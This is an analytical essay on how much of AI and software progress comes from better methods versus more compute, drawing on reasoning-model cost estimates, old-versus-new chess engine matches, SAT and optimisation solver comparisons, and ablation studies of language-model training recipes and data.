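In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first model to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve its chain of reasoning. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) fitted an S-curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. They estimated a gain of about 9 on a test of advanced science questions. Across three science and maths tests and several pairs of models, including two Claude models, their estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

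The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. Spending that extra compute on more pretraining would have produced at most a 1.2-fold gain. The rest of the tenfold gain came from training the model on a different task and from the longer reasoning that this made useful, so it counts as a change of method. Once developers had made that change, adding more reinforcement learning or reasoning time scaled up the same method.

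The estimate is rough because the companies have not disclosed which models the reasoning models started from, and there were few data points. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, while maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, tended to improve most. Even so, a single change worth roughly ten times the compute is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress consists almost entirely of small inventions.

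Like other compute-equivalent gains, the figure leaves out the compute used to run the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used two to three times as many tokens per answer as its predecessor, and turning on its extended thinking multiplied that by 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half the gain to the new training and half to the longer thinking.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks longer reasoning contributed more than the new training. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers than its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so he estimated how well it would do with the same number of tokens. On one maths test, the new training alone added 6 percentage points, and using up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28. Longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain on that test, 63% on the science test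 and 92% on a harder maths test.

The change still counts as an invention given Ord's figures, because he also credits reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use such long reasoning well. But the figures mean that users have to pay for most of the benefit each time they use the model.

### Ord's argument about cost

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart in which accuracy on a maths competition rose in a nearly straight line as compute increased. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that many people misread the chart. Its horizontal axis was logarithmic, so the line showed that steady gains in accuracy required exponentially increasing amounts of compute.

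Exponential growth in compute is typical of brute force, where a system tries the same basic approach over and over. Ord compared OpenAI's chart with the repeated-sampling results in *Large Language Monkeys* and found that both looked fairly straight between about 20% and 80%. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but argues that the chart can't show this. A steeper line or a higher plateau would be convincing evidence, whereas moving the whole curve to the left only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor.

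His main example is o3, o1's successor, which scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. It used about $3,000 of compute per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. In a later thread, Ord (2025) reported that the estimate for a cheaper version of o3 had risen tenfold, and he presumed that the $3,000 should be $30,000. o1's best score had been 32%, but o1 had used far less compute, so the difference between the scores is weak evidence of how much the method had improved.

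Ord thought more reinforcement learning looked even less promising. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated from OpenAI's charts that using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised a score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

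Early increases in reinforcement learning still brought gains for little extra compute because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning grows tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only about 9%. But if it already equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that developers had nearly exhausted the gains that reinforcement learning could bring for little extra compute and would have to rely on longer reasoning.

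### Falling prices, better methods and valuable tasks

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the high cost of a new capability doesn't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them on better chips. But the small models can be brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so prices for real work may fall more slowly.

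ARC-AGI gives a more dramatic example from 2026. Ord had expected the cost of o3's result to fall about fourfold a year, and guessed that AI would beat 88% at a human price in less than six years, but it took little more than one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same version of the test at $0.52 per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is more than 5,000 times cheaper than even the original estimate for o3. By 2026 this was a famous benchmark that developers had good reason to train for, so the fall in price is probably far from typical. But it shows that the price of a first success can be a poor guide to the price a year later.

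Better methods can also change the returns to compute. Epoch AI doubts Ord's factor of 10,000, because he read it from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also notes that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of a common older method. That comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it can't give a better figure for frontier models, but it does show that the slope depends on the recipe. The slope Ord measured may therefore not apply to the next one.

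In early 2026, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year" (*The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, 2026). The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about its earlier pace through September. But Ord had also said that benchmarks that ignore cost might not show a slowdown, since developers can keep scores rising by spending more per answer. The index is therefore evidence against a general stall in capability, but it provides little evidence about whether the gains were affordable.

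High costs also matter less when the answer is worth a lot. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem a $100 query could not. Few everyday uses could justify that price, so this reply applies mainly to research and other work where a single success is very valuable.

For ordinary work, it makes sense to compare an AI agent's cost with that of a person doing the same task. Longer tasks also cost more in human wages, so a rising cost per task doesn't by itself show diminishing returns. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord divided the cost of an AI agent's work by the hours a human would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute software tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks, the same rate as a human engineer. On tasks at the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 per human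 hour. Ord warns that these prices may be several times too high, because METR had only estimated them for OpenAI's models. Even so, the agents became expensive mainly near the longest tasks they could manage. A two-hour task should be well within the limits of a later model with a longer horizon, and so cost much less per human hour.

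## Old chess programs on new computers

The effects of hardware and method are hard to separate in language models, because developers change both at once and rarely rerun an old method at today's scale. Chess programs, or engines, are easier to study. Some engines from the 1990s still run, so anyone can run an old engine on a fast computer or slow a new one to the speed of an old machine. Games between the two then give the difference in Elo. An engine picks a move by searching through the positions that could follow and evaluating them, so the number of positions it examines per move is a convenient measure of its inference compute.

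### Two comparisons with different answers

In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a pair of experiments, which he described in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

1. Run the old engine on the hardware of its day, and find out how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on the hardware of its own day, and find out how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

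He imagined that the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware to match the old level of play, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new level. The compute-equivalent gain would then be 100 at the old level and 10,000 at the new one.

The answers differ when an improvement is scale-dependent. Suppose programmers find a way to skip unpromising moves, but it works only in deep searches. It saves a modern computer most of the work but doesn't help a 1995 computer, which can't search that deep, so the old engine's programmers had no reason to look for it. Matching the old engine therefore measures progress on the task that engine was built for, while matching the new engine also measures adaptation to bigger computers. In Christiano's illustration, adaptation would account for the remaining factor of 100.

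Matching the old engine can understate what programmers could achieve, because hardly anyone still tries to make engines play well on very slow machines. Both comparisons can also overstate progress in methods if the new engine relies on knowledge that took a lot of compute to produce, such as tables of solved endgames. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge if the old engine's developers could not have afforded to produce it.

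### A modern engine on a 1994 desktop

A forum user called Hippke had already done much of the first experiment. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), he tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines without a neural network. He simulated 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of Stockfish 8 and a series of older engines, varying the number of positions examined but keeping memory constant. He then used old benchmarks to work out which past computers ran at each speed.

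At full tournament strength, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a good home computer from 1997, its rating was about 3,000. Its rating fell to 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second, which is slightly slower than an Intel 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run. By contrast, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

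Hippke estimated an error of about 20% in the compute figures and up to two years in the dates. The 1994 date may also be optimistic, because he did not limit the memory to what a machine of that time would have had. Comparing engines with Kasparov is also uncertain, because Elo ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, as the Stockfish developers warn. But the gap between a desktop computer and Deep Blue is so large that these errors hardly affect the main result.

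In 2021, Hippke ran an old engine on modern hardware. Christiano had suggested Fritz, the 1995 computer champion, but it lacked a suitable interface, so Hippke used Rebel 6, another strong engine of the 1990s. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium computer. Hippke let it examine about 200 times as many positions per move and had it play 1,911 games against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which put its rating at about 2,690. The extra compute therefore added only about 274 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the old computer and Stockfish on the new one.

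Compute mattered more over a shorter period. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast in the meantime, and that much extra compute closed half the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list. The share of progress due to hardware depends on how old the engine is, because an old engine gains less from each further doubling of compute while new engines keep getting better.

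Christiano later used Hippke's measurements to compare Fritz with Stockfish 8. He estimated that about 20 years of software improvements would have let a team win the 1995 championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. But at the modern level of play, software looked much more important, because the old engines could not be scaled up that far.

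A fiftyfold gain in 20 years means that efficiency doubled every three and a half years, while the 32-fold gain between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 means that it doubled every 19 months. So a single figure for "algorithmic progress in chess" means little without a level of play. The level also affects how far ahead a small group could get. In 1995, a rival with 50 times the compute could have kept up with a team that secretly had two decades of future chess ideas. At today's level of play, extra compute would probably not be enough to keep up with such a team.

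### What a doubling of compute is worth

Tests of Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, show diminishing returns to compute. In each match, one copy examined twice as many positions per move as the other. The last column gives the faster copy's expected score, calculated from the Elo difference, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Positions per move | Elo gained by doubling | Score of the faster copy |
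|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 85% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 77% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 69% |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 | 63% |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 | 61% |

A player's strength on the Bradley–Terry scale doubles with every 120 Elo points. In the top row, doubling the compute multiplies strength by 5.7, so the returns are much better than linear. They become sublinear only at around half a million positions per move, and in the bottom row a doubling multiplies strength by 1.6. On this scale, Premise 1 is false for very small searches but true at the speeds modern engines reach.

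The gain per doubling of compute varies between engines. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke gave rough figures of 300 points at very small compute, 70 at the speeds engines normally use, and 30 at the high end. For Stockfish 8, he measured a gain of only 14 points when he doubled the time for a whole game from 45 to 90 seconds. That result came from 100 games, so the error could easily be larger than 14 points.

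Returns have diminished less for the field as a whole. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that exponential growth in computing power brought linear improvements. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the progress. In chess, each doubling of computing power added roughly the same number of Elo points, whereas the gain per doubling for Houdini or Stockfish 8 keeps falling. The field's gains probably stayed steady because programmers replaced each engine before its returns fell too far. If so, some of the progress that the study attributes to computing power also depended on new methods.

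Matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate rating gains. Stockfish 13 was rated 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish team's own matches, but 379 points above it on the independent list. The gains in the Houdini table are probably too large for the same reason.

Draws have the opposite effect. A perfect player can't improve, and two nearly perfect players will probably draw every game. In *Doubling of time control*, a 2016 forum discussion, one contributor extrapolated from the engine Komodo's games against itself and estimated that at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, every game would be a draw and doubling the time would gain nothing. So some of the flattening comes from the game itself, much as test scores flatten near 100%.

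### Thousands of small patches

Stockfish is free software, and anyone can propose a change to its code, called a patch. Volunteers lend their computers to a testing system called Fishtest, which has the changed version play the current one. The project uses the results to decide whether to accept the patch.

Most patches have such a small effect that a fixed match of a few hundred games would reveal almost nothing. Fishtest instead uses a test that continues until the evidence is strong enough. It compares two hypotheses about the patch's true value in Elo, a lower one and a higher one, and keeps updating this number:

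LLR = ln(probability of the results if the higher value is true / probability if the lower value is true)

The patch passes if the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. At either threshold, the results are about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision at about 5% if one of the hypotheses is exactly right.

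*Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces data on how small an improvement can pass fishtest's tests. A patch first had to pass a test with limits of −0.5 and 1.5 Elo in short games, then one with limits of 0.25 and 1.75 Elo in games six times as long. Making the engine 1% faster gained about 2.1 Elo in the short games and 1.4 in the long ones. A 0.7% speed-up, worth about 1 Elo, had an even chance of passing the long test.

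Fishtest also checks changes meant to simplify the code, which pass if they appear to do little or no harm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241012-1430* (2024) records one by Linmiao Xu that rounded some numbers in the evaluation. In 57,696 short games, the new version won 200 more than it lost, a margin worth about one Elo point. In 93,786 long games, it won 147 more than it lost, worth about half a point.

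These small changes have added up to large gains. The Stockfish developers put version 14, from 2021, at least 400 points above version 7, a top engine in 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. They also report that Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. That is a compute-equivalent gain of at least six in just over three years.

This is some of the clearest evidence for premise 3, because a public record shows each patch, its author and its measured effect. But Fishtest was built to find small improvements to an existing engine, so it is not surprising that it finds many. A completely new design might need months of work before it played better than the current version.

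### The neural evaluation of 2020

The largest single change to Stockfish came in August 2020, when a small neural network replaced the rules the engine had used to judge positions. Experts had written those rules by hand, based on chess concepts, and tuned them with Fishtest. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes the network, which was trained on evaluations of millions of positions. It is fast enough for an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only some of its inputs, so the engine can reuse most of the previous calculation.

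The network gained about 93 points in a test of 60,000 short games, and 89 points in a test of 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, another patch the same month gained 20 more points by going back to the handwritten rules when one side was far ahead in pieces.

The Computer Chess Index (2026) publishes ratings for each version at three game lengths. These ratings show how much of the total gain came at once.

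| Versions | Period | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | Feb 2018 to Jan 2020 | +75 | +94 | +43 |
| 11 to 12 | Jan to Sept 2020 | +168 | +105 | +90 |
| 12 to 18 | Sept 2020 to Jan 2026 | +227 | +139 | +135 |

Version 12, the first release with the network, accounted for roughly a third of the total gain over eight years at all three game lengths. It also contained ordinary patches, so not all of that third came from the network. Even so, innovation in Stockfish was clearly more uneven than the stream of one-point patches suggests.

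But this large advance did not come from a small, isolated team. The method was first used in engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish's announcement credits 15 contributors with bringing it over. Much of its value also came later. Its initial advantage over the handwritten evaluation was about 90 points. When the developers removed the handwritten evaluation in August 2023, it was about 250 points behind, according to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. The gap may have grown partly because the old rules were neglected, but people had also improved the networks and their training.

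Compute also contributed to the change. The developers trained Stockfish 18's networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a separate neural-network engine. A comparison with an older engine counts only the positions that Stockfish examines during a game, so it treats the benefit of all this training as an improvement in method. Christiano would have excluded the training because nobody could have done it in 1995.

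Stockfish remained the leading engine in 2026, when versions 18 and 19 were both released. Its developers say that Stockfish 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18 and consistently wins engine championships. Independent tests have shown smaller gains. Version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 in the developers' tests, but between 10 and 31 on the Computer Chess Index. In long games on that index, Stockfish gained about 78 points a year from version 9 to version 14, but only about 15 a year from version 14 to version 18. Good ideas may be getting harder to find, or there may be so many draws that even a much better engine can gain few points.

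### Three decades of ratings

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks at the best engine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It finds no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest jump it notes, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

Even that jump was partly due to hardware. The association began testing some engines on a much faster computer just as a strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list. Other rating lists that hadn't changed hardware also showed a large jump at that time, so the new engine caused some of it.

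The history ends before Stockfish added a neural network in version 12. On the Computer Chess Index, the gain from version 11 to version 12 equals about two to four and a half years of progress at the pace of the previous two years, depending on the length of the games. That is similar to the jump in 2008 and well below ten years.

Chess engines also improved slowly enough for people to anticipate their progress. AI Impacts estimates that engines took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to surpassing the best human. On the Swedish list, they passed the highest human rating in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory.

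Chess may not be typical, though. One respondent pointed out that Christiano had chosen chess for its long history and consistent measurements, a choice that favours fields with slow and steady progress. The respondent argued that in other fields a single paper has sometimes cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

### The same experiment with problem solvers

Researchers have also tested both old and new programs on both old and new computers in two fields of more practical use. One is SAT solving, where a program looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019. Each solver ran on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, with 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems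 at least one solver in each group solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

The new computer alone adds 37 solved problems, and so do the new solvers alone. Together they add 111, which is 37 more than the sum of their separate effects. These three gains correspond to Christiano's three factors: bigger computers, better software, and software adapted to bigger computers. The equal split is a coincidence, and the estimate for the last factor may be too low because the new solvers on the new computer had already solved almost all the problems.

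The adaptation is even clearer in individual solvers. MapleSat, which won a major competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily to modern machines. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and just 76 on the new one.

The field's methods also changed greatly in the late 1990s, when solvers began to learn from failed attempts and avoid repeating the same mistake. Fichte and colleagues tested the older and newer approaches using programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same style. On the 1999 computer, the older approach solved 6 problems and the newer one solved 31. On the 2019 computer, the older approach solved 4 and the newer one solved 98. As with the Transformer, much of the benefit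 of the newer approach came only as computers got faster.

The other field is mathematical programming, which companies use to plan things such as routes and schedules. In a linear problem, the solver chooses quantities that minimise a cost within a set of limits. In a mixed-integer problem, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, which usually makes the problem much harder. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) estimated that hardware became about 20 times faster over those two decades, while better algorithms made solvers about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones.

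Those averages include only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. A standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems included 149 that no old solver could finish in that time, even on a modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in under two minutes. Koch and colleagues did not convert this into a speed-up, because the result would depend mostly on the time limit for the old solvers. Counting unfinished problems as finished at the limit gives a 37-fold speed-up with a one-hour limit and a 335-fold speed-up with a 24-hour limit. Some of the progress may also be specific to these problems, since developers had used them to tune their solvers.

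More compute alone would not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 of the problems tested took them between 2 and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times as fast would have let them solve few more problems within two hours. They solved most of the other problems either fairly quickly or not at all. Koch and colleagues conclude that faster computers mainly speed up work on problems that are already solvable, and that solving new ones takes better algorithms. This supports premise 2 more directly than the chess results do, because solving a new problem is useful in itself.

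*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the progress in algorithms to decades of incremental improvements rather than to any single technique. Many of the techniques also make each other more effective. For example, if one step removes some of the variables before the main search, another step can often remove more. According to Koch and colleagues, each new idea now helps with a smaller share of problems than earlier ones, although every release still brings significant improvements.

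## New training methods for language models

Directly comparing the training methods of 2014 and 2023 would cost far more than Hippke's chess matches, because a model would first have to be trained with each set of methods. The best-known early estimate of how much the methods had improved therefore relied on published results. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered the loss, size, amount of training data and date of 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

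One study fitted a scaling law like Hoffmann's, but counted each year of progress in methods as a constant percentage increase in a model's effective size and effective data. If the model size needed for a given loss halves every 24 months and the data needed halves every 12, the compute needed halves every 8 months. Training compute is proportional to size times data, so the two halving rates add (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8).

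In the published version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 7.5 months. This is their central estimate across the different formulas they tried. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 22,000 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold in those years, and in a separate calculation, larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the performance gains.

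The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and the dataset contains no direct evidence of even a 10,000-fold gain. The 90% interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the total gain over nine years would be only about 30-fold. The interval is wide partly because newer models usually also had more compute.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the Transformer accounted for a factor of 9.6, or 23% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Taken at face value, this supports premise 3, because it would mean that most of the progress came from other changes. But their formula assumes that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally, which they warned might be wrong.

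### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find the changes behind the 22,000 figure. They trained a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then ran ablations, replacing one component at a time with an older version. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain of each newer version.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
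| Normalisation, which keeps numbers inside the network in a workable range | After each step | Before each step | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which tells the network the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a simple non-linear operation inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are as training goes on | Several | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

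None of these changes alone halves the compute needed, and together they save less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built an older Transformer by reverting every component except the optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version is 3.55 times as efficient as this one, but the measured advantage was only 1.33 times, or 2.7 times on another reading of the same runs. For the full change from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold efficiency gain, while the experiments showed a 7.9-fold gain.

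The suggested explanation is that the parts of a design are made to work together. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing it with a modern engine in that car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. This matters for premise 3 because many small published gains can appear to add up to a large improvement when they don't.

Some changes are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from earlier research. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Even with these included, the combined factor at small scale stayed below 100.

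### How one invention produces a steady trend

Scale could account for the missing factor of several hundred. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, older Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each family's reducible loss. The last column is derived from the exponents of those fits.

| Method | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
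|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Older Transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the modern one's advantage hardly changes with scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so it needs more compute than a Transformer for each further reduction in loss.

An imaginary pair of methods with round exponents shows what follows. The old method's reducible loss is C^(−0.075) and the new method's is C^(−0.10), where *C* is compute, so they perform equally well with one unit. If a developer trains a model the new way with budget *B*, the compute *C* that the old way needs to match it is given by:

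C^(−0.075) = B^(−0.10), so C = B^(4/3)

The compute-equivalent gain is *C* divided by *B*, which is B^(1/3).

| Budget with the new method | Reducible loss | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 100 million | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 1 trillion | 1,000 |

Written as a function of the old method's compute, the same gain is *f(C)* = C^(1/4).

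Suppose the budget grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. The gain then grows by 60% a year, reaching 10 after about five years and 100 after about ten. On a logarithmic axis, this growth forms a straight line, just as a steady stream of small inventions would. Here, though, there was only one invention, and all later growth came from larger budgets. If budgets stopped growing, the line would go flat immediately.

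Gundlach and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their fitted curves. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 value of the compute trend for notable models.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

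The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Without the first row, the total would be less than 10.

The rebalancing in the second row corrected a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow about as fast as model size. By the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, a developer with 10²² FLOP would have trained a model with 41 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens under the old rule, when about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens would have been better. The old rule wasted almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but multiplied the compute needed by about 7 at 10²³ FLOP, so correcting it became more valuable as budgets grew. It is unclear how many developers had followed the old rule, so the historical gain may be smaller than 3.7.

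These results count against premise 3 for network design and training recipes up to 2023, because most of the gain came from one large change, even though most changes were small. They fit the argument's conclusion better, since the gain still arrived gradually.

### The choice of reference method

When gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each using the same method with more compute than the last. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers of equal budget.

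Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much compute someone still using LSTMs would need to keep up. The second is more relevant to a developer who already uses Transformers and wants to know whether methods are improving. A forecaster who treats the 63% as a forecast of new ideas would expect progress even if no new ideas appeared.

The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that this effect explains most of Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. A reader replied that the data includes many Transformers of different sizes and dates, so if newer ones were no better than older ones with the same compute, the statistical fit should have found no progress after 2018. The objection is good in principle, but date and compute are so closely linked that the comparison is very noisy. Ho and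 colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents could vary, and these fitted nearly as well as the one they chose. Their data therefore can't show which account is right.

### How far the extrapolation holds

The LSTM runs that Gundlach and colleagues relied on used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 depends on the fitted curve holding over another five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents have a large effect. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, making the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller lowered the total from 3,360 to 485, and making it 25% larger raised the total to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress between those two totals.

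The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for the optimiser SGD. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than its rivals for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that removed most of the difference.

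The experiments could understate the advantage of Transformers, because the models read passages of only 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues note that the advantage may be larger on longer texts. Earlier evidence on scaling exponents is also mixed. One study of speech found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, while other studies found that changing the architecture or optimiser made little difference to the exponent.

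The total of 3,360 could thus easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000, a gap that might come from the uncertain exponents, many small changes that nobody tested, or better training data.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from the same dataset, so their experiments can't measure improvements in data. Ho and colleagues can't separate better data from better algorithms, because either one reduces the amount of text a model needs to reach a given loss. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain, since much of it is better data.

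Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They chose one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest dataset, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger part of the web. Its makers filtered it with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

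Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain (1.51-fold a year), and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year). Using the newest data and recipe together gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years (1.57-fold a year). Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, which overstates the total, as it did in the ablations.

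This is consistent with the finding that the Transformer mattered most. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and Patel and Han looked for the best balance of model size and data for every combination, so their comparison excludes both of the large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. The gain of 3.7 comes only from later refinements, which had a small effect in both studies.

The gains from data look more like what premise 3 describes. Each new dataset combined many steps of collecting, extracting and filtering text by different organisations, which published their results. But progress was uneven. The Pile, which adds sources such as patents, computer code and legal opinions, scored much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests reward general English prose. A programming test would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

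Data quality may also matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has too little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

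The recipes may help by more than the factor of 3.7 at large scale. Patel and Han think the recipes' main contribution was to make huge training runs possible by preventing numerical breakdowns and memory shortages. Small experiments can't show that benefit, since small runs would have succeeded without the recipes.

Most datasets in the comparison are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers can't improve the selection from one archive indefinitely, so further gains will need new sources or synthetic data (text generated by AI models). Patel and Han did not test synthetic data.

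One use of AI-generated data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. But researchers usually leave out the teacher's training when they count the small model's compute. Distillation can therefore look like a huge gain in efficiency even though it doesn't help anyone build the first model at that level of capability.

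### What remains after 2018

Byrnes tries to account for everything that has improved the core learning method since the Transformer, apart from rebalancing model size and data. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for newer techniques they did not test. Multiplied together, these give just under 10, or about 30% a year. He stresses that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

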